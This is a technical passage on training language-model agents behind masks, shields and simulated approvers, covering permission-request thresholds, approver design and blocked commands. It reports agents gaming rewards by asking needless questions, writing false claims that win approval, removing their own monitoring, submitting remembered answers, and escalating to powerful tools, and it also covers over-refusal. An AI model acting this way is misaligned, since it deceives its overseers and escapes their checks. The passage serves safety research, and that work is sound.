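$$\pi(\texttt{purge}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.3\sqrt3 + 0.1/\sqrt3} \approx \frac{0.6}{1.177} \approx 0.51$$

Before training, the probability of `purge` was 0.6. The small drop came entirely from `archive` becoming more likely, because the agent received no feedback about `purge`. Even if training had raised the masked probability of `archive` to 0.99, `purge` would still have a probability of about 0.26. If training had taught the agent to use `archive` and `read` equally often, the probability of `purge` would have risen to 0.63. If the mask had permitted only one tool, that tool's masked probability would have been 1 from the start, so training would have changed nothing.

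A real language model uses the same weights to compute logits in every state, rather than having separate logits for each, so an update in one state can raise or lower a masked logit in another. For example, if the agent often earns rewards by calling `purge` after making a backup, it may also become more inclined to call `purge` without one, and the mask would hide this. The 0.51 is therefore not a forecast for any particular agent.

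### Masks, penalties and a harvesting game

Huang and Ontañón measured the effect of removing a mask in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. They trained a neural network, not a language model, to harvest resources and carry them to a base, and it received a point for each harvest and each delivery. Each action had eight parts, including the unit to command, the type of action and the target of an attack. Usually only two units could take orders, so a random choice of unit was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and about 0.3% of the time on a 24×24 map.

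One group of learners trained with a mask that blocked invalid choices of unit and attack target. The others could choose any action but received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid one. All trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and the scores are averages over four runs.

| Map | Score with the mask | Score with the best penalty | Score after lifting the mask | Choices of an invalid unit per game after lifting the mask |
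|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the larger maps, the learners without a mask rarely found any reward. On the 10×10 map, they needed 1.6% to 3.4% of the training time to earn their first point, compared with 0.05% for the masked learners. The largest penalty discouraged exploration so much that learners trained with it failed even on the smallest map.

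Huang and Ontañón conclude that masked learners still behave usefully without the mask, and the scores support this. The last column matters more for safety. Since a game lasts at most 200 steps, the column shows that most of the learner's choices on the two largest maps were invalid. The game discards an invalid action, but a computer would run a forbidden command. In most of the runs with a penalty, by contrast, the learners had almost stopped choosing invalid units, but they hadn't learned to harvest.

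They also tested a "naive" version, which applied the mask when sampling actions but not when updating the policy. It scored about as well as the correct version, and better on the smallest map, but its policy changed far more between updates. On the 24×24 map, it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct version.

Zabounidis and colleagues explain why learning without a mask can fail, again in games rather than language models. In the survival game Craftax, the learner can descend only when it stands on a staircase. Everywhere else the action is useless, so training makes it less likely. Because the same weights are used in every state, descending also becomes less likely on staircases before the learner reaches one. The probability of descending where it was possible started at 1 in 43 and fell below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. With a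 mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The same could happen to a coding agent if training penalised a command that is usually dangerous but occasionally necessary, such as a purge after a backup.

The mask preserved the action but didn't teach the learner when to use it. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the best masked learners scored 45.6 with the true masks and −0.9 with masks predicted by the network. These learners weren't trained to predict masks, so wrong masks may account for part of the drop.

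Their remedy is to keep the mask during training and also teach the network to predict which actions the mask allows. A learner trained this way scored 43.2 when it used its predicted masks instead of the true ones, about the same as a learner trained without any mask. For a language-model agent, the equivalent would be an extra training task of predicting whether a call is currently permitted. The mask already supplies the correct answers, at least for tool names and listed values.

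## Teaching the agent to ask permission, with simulated approvers

A mask works only if software can decide in advance which calls are allowed, and for some calls only a person can decide. In one case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent could not have learned this from the files, but it could have asked the user.

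A permission request is an action with its own drawbacks and consequences. A learned guard checks calls without being asked, but here the agent has to recognise when asking is worthwhile.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a call does harm, *H* the size of the harm in units of reward, *c* the cost of asking, and *d* the share of harmful requests that the approver catches. If the agent acts without asking, its expected loss is *pH*. If it asks, it always pays *c*, and the harm still happens when the approver misses it. Asking is better when

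$$pH > c + p(1-d)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,d\,H > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{dH}$$

Suppose the penalty is 10 for deleting the wrong branches, ten times the reward for a finished task, and 0.1 for asking a question. With a perfect approver, the agent should ask when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. With a less reliable approver, it should ask less often, because each question is less useful. If the approver misses a fifth of harmful requests, the threshold rises to 1.25%.

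Approvers also refuse some harmless calls. If an approver refuses a share *f* of them, and each such refusal causes a loss of *V*, the condition becomes *pdH* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fV*. With *f* at 5% and *V* at 1, the threshold for *p* rises to about 1.9% for the approver that misses a fifth of dangerous calls. For an approver that refuses every call, the threshold is 10%.

Training makes the agent ask more or less often according to the rewards, without the agent calculating any of this. The tests don't measure damage to colleagues' branches, so asking would only slow the agent down unless the trainer detects that damage in a replica of the shared server and lowers the score for it.

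Even when the score is right, GRPO can distort the threshold by dividing by the standard deviation, as it does with penalties for blocked commands. Suppose the clean-up task has harmless and harmful versions that look the same to the agent. In each group of eight rollouts, four delete the branches immediately and four first ask a perfect approver. All eight finish the task.

| Version of the task | Reward for acting | Reward for asking | Advantage of acting, without division by the standard deviation | Advantage of acting, with the division |
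|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.9 | +0.05 | +1 |
| Harmful | −9 | 0.9 | −4.95 | −1 |

Without the division, the two effects balance when 1% of the versions are harmful, which is the correct threshold. With the division, they balance at 50%, so the agent would learn to delete without asking even if deleting caused harm 40% of the time. A developer who wants to train an agent to ask about rare dangers should therefore leave out the division.

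### Designing the approver

During training, a program or another model acts as the approver. The developer must decide what the approver sees and knows, how it fails, and whether the agent has to obey it.

In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a language-model approver sees the user's request exactly as typed and the agent's request to approve one action. It is instructed to deny anything that the user didn't ask for or that could harm the user. The paper also simulates two simpler approvers. One trusts the agent's own description of the action whenever it sees one, and the other compares the whole approval request with what it should contain.

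Anthropic tried giving different information to the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code. The classifier now receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Including these made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested. A simulated approver for the clean-up task should therefore receive the user's instruction and the exact deletion command.

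A more realistic simulated approver decides using only what a person would see. In a replica, the trainer could run the command on a copy first and show the approver the result, but the approver would then be far better than any person at knowing what a command will do, and the agent could learn to leave all judgement to it. The trainer can instead use the true outcome only to calculate the reward. A harmful deletion then lowers the score even if the approver allowed it, so the agent still benefits from checking who owns the branches before it asks.

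*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that can refuse and delay. A fixed program approves, declines or defers each request, based on the proposed actions, the simulated time, the user's character, earlier decisions and the current level of trust. A language model only puts the decision into words. The program doesn't approve actions it doesn't recognise. If several actions need approval together and the agent lists only some, the program approves none of them. While the user is asleep or otherwise unavailable, messages don't arrive and requests get no decision. An agent that asks at midnight can therefore wait all night for an answer, and this delay rewards asking early or finding other work in the meantime.

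A fixed program also lets the developer control the error rate. For example, it could approve one harmful request in five at random, which sets *d* at 80%.

In the same system, the environment checks each action against the program's recorded decision, so a carelessly worded reply can't grant extra permission. The developer could use the same check to block every risky call until an approval is recorded. That is sensible for calls that reach real services, but it forces the agent to ask every time, which removes the choice that training is meant to improve. In a disposable replica, the developer can instead let unapproved calls run, subtract any harm from the reward, and add a penalty if the agent acts after a refusal.

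### Approvers that teach bad habits

An approver that agrees to every request catches no dangerous ones, so *d* is zero and asking is never justified, however great the danger. Training would then teach the agent never to ask.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the problem as a game between an agent and an overseer. At each step, a fixed model proposes an action. The agent chooses to "play" or "ask", and at the same time the overseer chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The overseer can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent chooses to ask and the overseer chooses to oversee. Otherwise, the proposed action runs unchanged.

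If asking and overseeing both carry a penalty, these rules can leave the agent never asking and the overseer always trusting. The agent gains nothing by asking an overseer who always trusts it, and the overseer gains nothing by overseeing an agent that never asks. Neither can do better by changing alone, even if the proposed actions are disastrous.

Overman and Bayati prove that a better arrangement exists when both players share a reward that penalizes safety violations and interaction. It is the safe combination of behaviour that needs the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. They also prove that, under certain conditions, giving the agent more autonomy can't hurt the human if it benefits the agent. These conditions include that asking is a burden for the agent, and that any gain a player makes by changing its own behaviour equals the change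 in a single shared quantity.

These proofs don't guarantee that training will avoid the trap, but it did in the experiments. In a grid world with lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava, and the overseer learned to intervene there. The overseer could only pick at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The main test used two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the agent's interface and one as the overseer. Their tasks had vague instructions that could lead to harm, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The two models trained at the same time and learned to ask and oversee mostly at risky points, which reduced violations.

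This is direct evidence that language models can learn when to ask. However, the model that proposed the actions didn't change during training, and the overseer adapted to the agent in a way a customer may not. A developer using a fixed approver can avoid the trap more simply by making sure from the start that the approver sometimes refuses harmful requests.

**Unpenalized questions** cause the opposite problem. If *c* is zero, the agent should ask whenever there is any chance of harm. Cursor's model Composer learned a version of this behavior. Jackson and colleagues explain that part of the reward came from the model's edits and that the model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers wanted questions when a prompt was ambiguous, but the reward kept favoring more of them. Through monitoring, the team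 noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and they changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have dropped steeply.

Composer avoided the risk of a bad score by asking questions, much as it had by making broken tool calls. A simulated user can prevent this by answering the question and letting the rollout continue, so that the agent is still scored on the finished work. Jackson and colleagues warn that users are much harder to simulate than computers, which is one reason they train on real interactions.

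An agent trained with a predictable approver learns to say whatever wins approval, even if it is false. Suppose the approver allows any deletion if the request mentions a backup. Some rollouts will mention one by chance, and their requests will succeed. GRPO then makes the phrase more common whether or not a backup exists. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier because the agent could use them to persuade it, for example by writing that a user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier. A simulated approver can read explanations more safely if the trainer checks their claims against the replica and penalises false ones. Testing the agent with a different approver would also show whether it has learned phrases that work only on the one used in training.

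### Asking at the right moment

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help an agent. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on shop and booking tasks with a simulated customer. They randomly replaced sentences in the customer's replies with "[inaudible]", and the customer didn't know which sentences the agent had missed.

On the shop tasks, training with a customer it could hear in full raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 47% to 54%. With about 40% of the customer's sentences hidden, the trained model's success rate fell to 41%. A model trained with equally unclear customers did no better, solving 39% of the tasks under the same conditions. Mixing clear and unclear customers during training, or gradually making them less clear, didn't produce a reliable gain either.

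The researchers then told agents on the booking tasks that replies might be incomplete. The agents asked five times as often after a gap, but success rose by only 1.9 points for an untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one. In 150 dialogues that appeared to have lost a needed detail, one request at the right point recovered far more than a request after every gap. The agents couldn't tell what was missing, and they flagged about half of the details they had already received.

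Bao and colleagues tried to fix this by giving credit to individual steps. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling that gap. The trainer then compares turns from different rollouts in which the agent described the same situation, so a useful question can earn more credit than a wasted one. On the booking tasks with unclear customers, a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO. This 4.8-point gain is smaller than the 6.1-point spread among three runs of one configuration, but the method also did better than GRPO with clear customers and with a larger model.

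These agents were asking for information, not permission, but the same difficulty probably arises when the missing detail is whether the user meant the shared branches. The results are also a reason not to assume that a more realistic approver makes training better.

### Refusal as an action

Microsoft's MOSAIC, described in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trains the agent on a related decision, whether to act or refuse. At each step, the agent writes a plan and can add an explicit safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool, which ends the task and records a reason. The check can recommend asking the user for clarification, but nobody answers during the rollout, so a question ends the attempt.

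The researchers trained three models on Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. For each task, the trainer ran four rollouts, and a language-model judge compared every pair. A rollout earned a point for each win and half a point for each tie.

The table shows results on benchmarks that the researchers didn't use in training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1. The first three measures come from AgentHarm and the last from ASB.

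| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |

Training affected the models differently. Qwen2.5 became safer but completed slightly less work. Phi-4, which had refused too much before training, became more useful but slightly less safe. Instructions that an attacker had planted in its prompt also succeeded more often, 28% of the time, up from 19%. The developer therefore has to measure both unsafe actions and unnecessary refusals for each model.

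Qwen2.5 refused 87% of harmful tasks when training compared pairs of rollouts, but 79% when each rollout got its own score. The researchers attribute the difference to the timing of refusals, which a single score may miss. Removing the explicit safety check lowered Qwen2.5's refusal rate to 59%. But trained Qwen3 used the check on only 0.1% of its turns in AgentHarm, so the check can't explain that model's improvement. Qwen3 also learned to write about a quarter as much text per turn, and the researchers credit its gain in completed tasks to fewer unproductive loops of reasoning.

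In the clean-up task, an agent that refused would protect the shared branches but leave the old ones in place. An agent that asked first could delete the old branches and still protect the shared ones, if the training environment included someone to answer.

### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training a commercial coding agent with a simulated user. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. So during reinforcement learning, a "user model" made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't undo them.

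The training rewarded the agent for leaving the user's edits alone. OpenAI added instructions to Codex's command-line program to make the agent ask about them. The agent could therefore earn the reward by silently working around the edits, without learning when to raise the conflict. The same set-up could train the agent to ask if the user model replied to its questions. The agent could describe the two versions, the user model could choose one, and the trainer could check whether the final files matched that choice.

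### What theory requires of a mentor

The threshold formula assumes that the agent can estimate the probability of harm. How can it do this for an action that nobody has tried? Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that learns only from a mentor. In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action for it. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes the payoff, and its overall chance of survival is the product of all the payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

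$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\ \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\ \text{agent's action})$$

The mentor's advice has to carry over to similar situations. If *x* is the current situation and *x*′ an earlier one, using the mentor's action for *x*′ in *x*, instead of the mentor's action for *x*, can change the payoff by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

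Their Theorem 4.1 shows that this isn't enough. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds *T* grows. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many sections, and advice about one reveals nothing about the others, so an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over many rounds a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

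Theorem 5.2 shows that the agent can avoid this problem if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes. To be simple enough, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations contain enough randomness. Both dimensions measure how complicated a pattern the class can fit.

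The algorithm asks at random in a small share of rounds, to learn which policies in the class agree with the mentor. It also asks whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action that the agent now proposes. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake cheap. With *n* as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and other constants omitted, the bounds are

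$$\mathbb E[R_T] = O\!\left(T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right), \qquad \mathbb E[\text{questions}] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\log T\right)$$

Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question therefore fall towards zero, but slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on that share after a million rounds is 10% when *n* is 1 and 72% when *n* is 10. Describing a language-model agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers, so the theorem gives no useful limit on how often such an agent would have to ask.

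The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. In their model, an action doesn't change how well the mentor could do later. They leave open whether similar guarantees are possible when actions can permanently alter the environment and the agent also has to earn a high reward. Both conditions usually apply to an agent with a shell. They didn't test a language model. Their rule still gives developers a sensible starting point, which is to teach the agent to ask when a situation is unlike those in which someone has already approved the same action.

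### How well people and classifiers approve

Real approvers are much worse than this ideal mentor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier figure was 93%. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands.

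Anthropic measured how attentively 1,053 paid testers reviewed permission prompts. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but the decline within a session is still a serious concern.

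With harm of 10 and a question cost of 0.1, these catch rates give very different thresholds.

| Approver | Harmful requests caught | Ask when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect approver | 100% | 1% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 1.1% |
| Testers, on average | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 20% |

Suppose the agent can also archive the branches instead of deleting them, for a penalty of 0.5. With the classifier as approver, asking is best when the probability of harm is between about 1% and 36%. With a tired tester as approver, asking is never best. Deleting without asking is best when the probability is below 5%, and archiving is best above that.

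An agent trained with a perfect approver would ask about every risk above 1%. That many questions would help tire the person answering them. A developer could lower the simulated approver's catch rate as questions accumulate, so that a needless question makes later ones less useful.

Classifiers don't get tired, but their error rates depend a lot on the test. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier version described in Anthropic's earlier account wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. A fast filter first flags calls, including 8.5% of harmless ones, and a slower check then reviews them. The slower check removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous calls that the filter had caught.

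In a later test with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate, 81%, on 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration scenarios. Many risky changes never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows edits to files inside the project without a check.

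### What an approval covers

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The request didn't cover an action with such wide effects.

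The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring made the same mistake. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to remove them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One applied an instruction about chat messages to security alerts, and the other removed its monitor to match a reference version of the program.

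An approval should name the action, its target and how long the permission lasts. "Yes, clean them up" leaves the agent to decide what "them" means. If the approval is instead "Delete the four listed branches on this machine, once", a program can compare it with the agent's next command. Any action the approval doesn't cover needs a new request.

The developer can also train the agent to stay within the limits of an approval. When the simulated approver permits the agent to delete local branches, the sandbox can also contain old branches on a replica of the shared server. If the agent deletes those without asking again, the trainer subtracts a penalty for the harm from the reward, even if the tests pass. The training tasks also need many follow-up commands that the approval does cover, with the usual penalty for each question. Otherwise, the agent will learn to ask again before every command.

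## When the shield blocks actions the agent needs

When a rule is too strict for the situation, an agent that can ask for permission may still get its command approved. During training, though, fixed rules determine whether most commands run, and they can block harmless commands as well as dangerous ones. If the agent needs a blocked command, it may have no other way to solve the task, succeed too rarely to learn, or learn a clumsy workaround.

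### Closed routes and rare successes

If a fifth of the training tasks need a tool that the filter blocks, every rollout of those tasks fails, and the agent can solve at most 80% of the set, however long it trains. An agent that would have solved 60% of both the blocked and the unblocked tasks without the filter solves only 48% of the set with it. Training also wastes a fifth of its computing time, because a group in which every rollout fails gives GRPO no learning signal.

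A filter can also leave every task solvable but harder. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of eight-rollout groups with at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

When each attempt has a 10% chance of success (*p*), about 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. If the filter halves *p* to 5%, the share falls to 34%. To collect the same number of groups with a success, the trainer then has to run about 1.7 times as many groups or double the group size to 16, which brings the share back to 56%.

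Rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training small coding agents, found that 51.6% of early rollouts fell in groups where all eight earned the same reward, 36 times the share expected if rollouts succeeded independently. The average success rate can therefore hide how a filter affects individual tasks. If a filter halves the average by making half the tasks impossible, 28% of groups contain a success, compared with 34% if it halves the success rate on every task. More training can raise a low success rate, but it can't help on tasks the filter has made impossible.

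The trainer in *Arctic-SWE* also retires a task after three consecutive groups in which all eight rollouts fail. This saves computing time and made no clear difference to accuracy. But it would also retire a task that the agent fails only because of the filter, and the success rate on the remaining tasks would still look good. A developer should therefore replay retired tasks without the filter before deciding they are too hard. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) likewise recommends that, when the solve rate stays flat, developers first check whether the agent can reach a solution at all.

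### What agents do instead

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 coding agents coped with restrictions while attempting 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three restriction levels. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights and an open network. The second level removed the administrator rights. The third also limited the network to 205 addresses that developers commonly use and made most of the file system read-only. When a restriction blocked an action, the agent received an ordinary system error with no explanation.

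At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost.

Agents rarely gave up on the 82 tasks that were still possible under the restrictions. The share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. The researchers also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. The median cost roughly tripled on both, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a set of programs from source. The workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other it fell from 90% to 29%.

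These agents were not trained under the restrictions. Training under them could turn such a workaround into a habit, so that an agent compiles from source even when it could install a package.

Sometimes an agent's substitute for a blocked action works but is still scored as a failure. In one task, the agents had to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. They built it in their own folder because the system folders were read-only, but the test checked only the usual locations, and all 36 runs failed. With a corrected test that also checked the agent's folder, 81% passed.

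Another task required the agent to count the tokens in a dataset that the network rule made unreachable. In one run, the download failed and the agent submitted the exact expected number, perhaps remembering it from its training data. Davidovich and colleagues found 13 runs that passed by submitting that number. If this happened in training, the block would have prevented the agent from counting the tokens, and GRPO would reward it for answers it hadn't worked out.

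A needless block can also push an agent towards a more dangerous tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between a narrow tool and a more powerful one when either would do. After the narrow tools failed, many agents quickly switched to the powerful ones. An agent that can't delete one file with a restricted tool might therefore turn to the shell.

### Allowing a little risk

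The water-tank shield forbids an action if it could possibly lead to harm, however unlikely that harm is. A probabilistic shield, like those that Tempest computes, forbids it only if the risk is too high. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk over a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty over unlimited time. Let *x*ₕ(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state *s* within *h* steps. It is 1 if *s* is already unsafe. For other states, *x*₀(*s*) is 0, and a program calculates the rest one step at a time:

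$$x_h(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s')$$

The shield permits action *a* if the sum for that action is at most a chosen threshold δ. It assumes that the learner will act as safely as possible afterwards.

The review demonstrates the threshold's effect with a simulated drone delivering a package between buildings. At each step, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

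| Learner | Route it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | The shortest and narrowest path | More crashes in training, slower learning |
| δ = 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Faster learning and higher reward than either alternative |
| δ = 0 | All the way around the building | Fewest crashes, but a lower final reward |

The two moderate shields blocked the worst routes and left the good one open, while the strictest shield blocked the good route too. This is one small grid world, but it shows that a shield can help learning at one level of strictness and harm it at another.

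The threshold doesn't limit the total risk, because the shield applies it to each step separately. Suppose the drone makes 20 moves per flight, and each time it can choose either a safe move or one with a 3% chance of a crash. A shield with a threshold of 3% permits every risky move, and a drone that takes them all crashes in 46% of flights. Another type of shield counts the risks that the learner has already taken, but it tends to be overcautious and is hard to compute.

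### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce the performance a learner eventually reaches. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, like the winning region of a formal shield. An action is safe in state *s* if every possible next state is in Ω. A perfect filter φ takes the state and the proposed action, and returns the action to run. It must meet two conditions:

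1. φ(*s*, *a*) is a safe action, whatever *a* is.
2. φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is safe.

The theorem has three parts. An agent trained with a perfect filter never leaves Ω. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges with the filter in place. Finally, if the learned policy π comes within ε of the best performance possible with the filter on, then π run through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe policy:

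$$V_\phi^{\pi}(s)\ge V_\phi^{*}(s)-\varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; V^{\phi\circ\pi}(s)\ge V_{\text{safe}}^{*}(s)-\varepsilon$$

Here *V* is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, φ∘π is the policy run through the filter, and a star marks the best achievable value. The proof works because the filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one, so the actions that can run are exactly the safe ones. Choosing the best proposal with the filter on is therefore the same problem as choosing the best safe action.

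The theorem compares the learner with the best *safe* policy, so missing out on reward that only unsafe actions could earn doesn't count as a loss. It also requires the developer to keep the same filter on after training.

In the experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting a wall or pillar. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop. Learners with this filter never broke a safety rule in five training runs per task. They performed as well as an unfiltered learner on the goal task and better on the circle task. A learned filter made some mistakes but still reduced violations.

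A command list for a language-model agent meets only some of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Does a command list meet it? |
|---|---|
| The filter stops every unsafe action and permits every safe one | No. As the `rm -rf` example showed, a list makes both kinds of error |
| The filter's decision can depend on the full state | No. The list reads only the command |
| The environment, reward and filter stay the same over time | Only in a fixed sandbox with fixed rules; outside services change, and developers edit their lists |
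| Every rollout starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe | Usually, in a fresh sandbox, but not if a purge is already pending |
| Rewards have an upper and a lower limit | Yes |
| The learning algorithm converges | GRPO has no such guarantee for a language model |

The first failure matters most, but the proof also works under a weaker condition that a developer can use. If a filter wrongly blocks some safe actions, the best achievable reward stays the same as long as at least one of the best ways to complete the task is still allowed. Blocking `pkill`, for example, does no harm in the long run if the agent can stop its server just as well by process number. But training is finite, and the agent may take a long time to find the remaining option. SAILR, a method discussed in the next section, comes with a bound on the performance lost when interventions do get in the way.

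### Language models trained behind strict rules

*Arctic-SWE* is evidence that a coding agent can learn well without open internet access. Its sandboxes blocked direct outgoing traffic but let agents install software through a package proxy, a server that fetches packages for them. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 62% of the problems in a standard benchmark. The researchers first had to remove nine of the 500 problems because their tests contacted outside websites and timed out regardless of what the agent submitted. We can't tell from the 62% how much the network rule hurt performance, since that would take a matching training run with an open network.

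*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) fits the limits to each task. A program called a broker rates every action on six kinds of authority, including writing, reaching outside the environment and making lasting changes. The broker rates each action before it runs and again from its observed effects, and keeps the higher rating for each kind. Each task has a list of the authority sufficient to complete it, and the agent loses reward for using authority only when it exceeds that list. A separate penalty for blocked actions has a weight of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for completing the task.

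The agent completed more tasks after training, even though such heavy penalties might have made it passive. In tests on 500 new tasks, completion rose from 69% to 99%, and the share of attempts in which the agent succeeded without exceeding its authority rose from 64% to 98%. These figures come from the best of three training runs; on a smaller test, the other two reached about 86% by the stricter measure. The tasks were also artificial. The study did not compare the tailored limits with a single rule list for all tasks, so it can't show how much the tailoring helped.

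The training did little to stop the agent from turning to powerful tools after a failure. On the benchmark from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the trained agent chose a needlessly powerful tool in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of which covered situations such as temporary failures and tempting shortcuts. The rate fell to 38.1%, and the agent completed slightly more scenarios than before. Practice with failures can therefore make an agent somewhat less likely to substitute a needlessly powerful tool.

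### Auditing the blocks

A developer can find many bad rules before any agent runs, by replaying the known solutions with the filter on. Davidovich and colleagues did this for all 89 tasks. The original solution still worked on 50. It failed on another 32, but the researchers could write a new solution that obeyed the rules. The remaining seven tasks were impossible under the rules. Those 32 tasks accounted for 83.5% of the extra failures among the tasks that were still possible.

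The method works best when the known solution is a sequence of commands. Many coding tasks come only with a finished patch. Replaying a patch tests whether the scoring still works, but not whether the agent can do the work needed to produce the patch.

Developers should log every block, recording the command, the rule, the relevant state, what the agent did next and whether the rollout succeeded. They should start auditing the log early in training, because an agent that has learned to avoid a useful command no longer triggers the rule, and the log stops showing the problem even though the agent still isn't using the command. With action masking, the agent can't attempt the forbidden call at all, so developers have to look at the probability the model gave the call before masking.

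Blocks cluster heavily. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals each, and five tasks produced half of all blocked actions. A random sample of blocks would therefore consist largely of one agent retrying one download. Sampling by rollout, and taking at most one block per rule from each, avoids this.

The reviewer labels each sampled block with two answers, and can run the blocked command in a disposable copy of the sandbox to see what it would have done.

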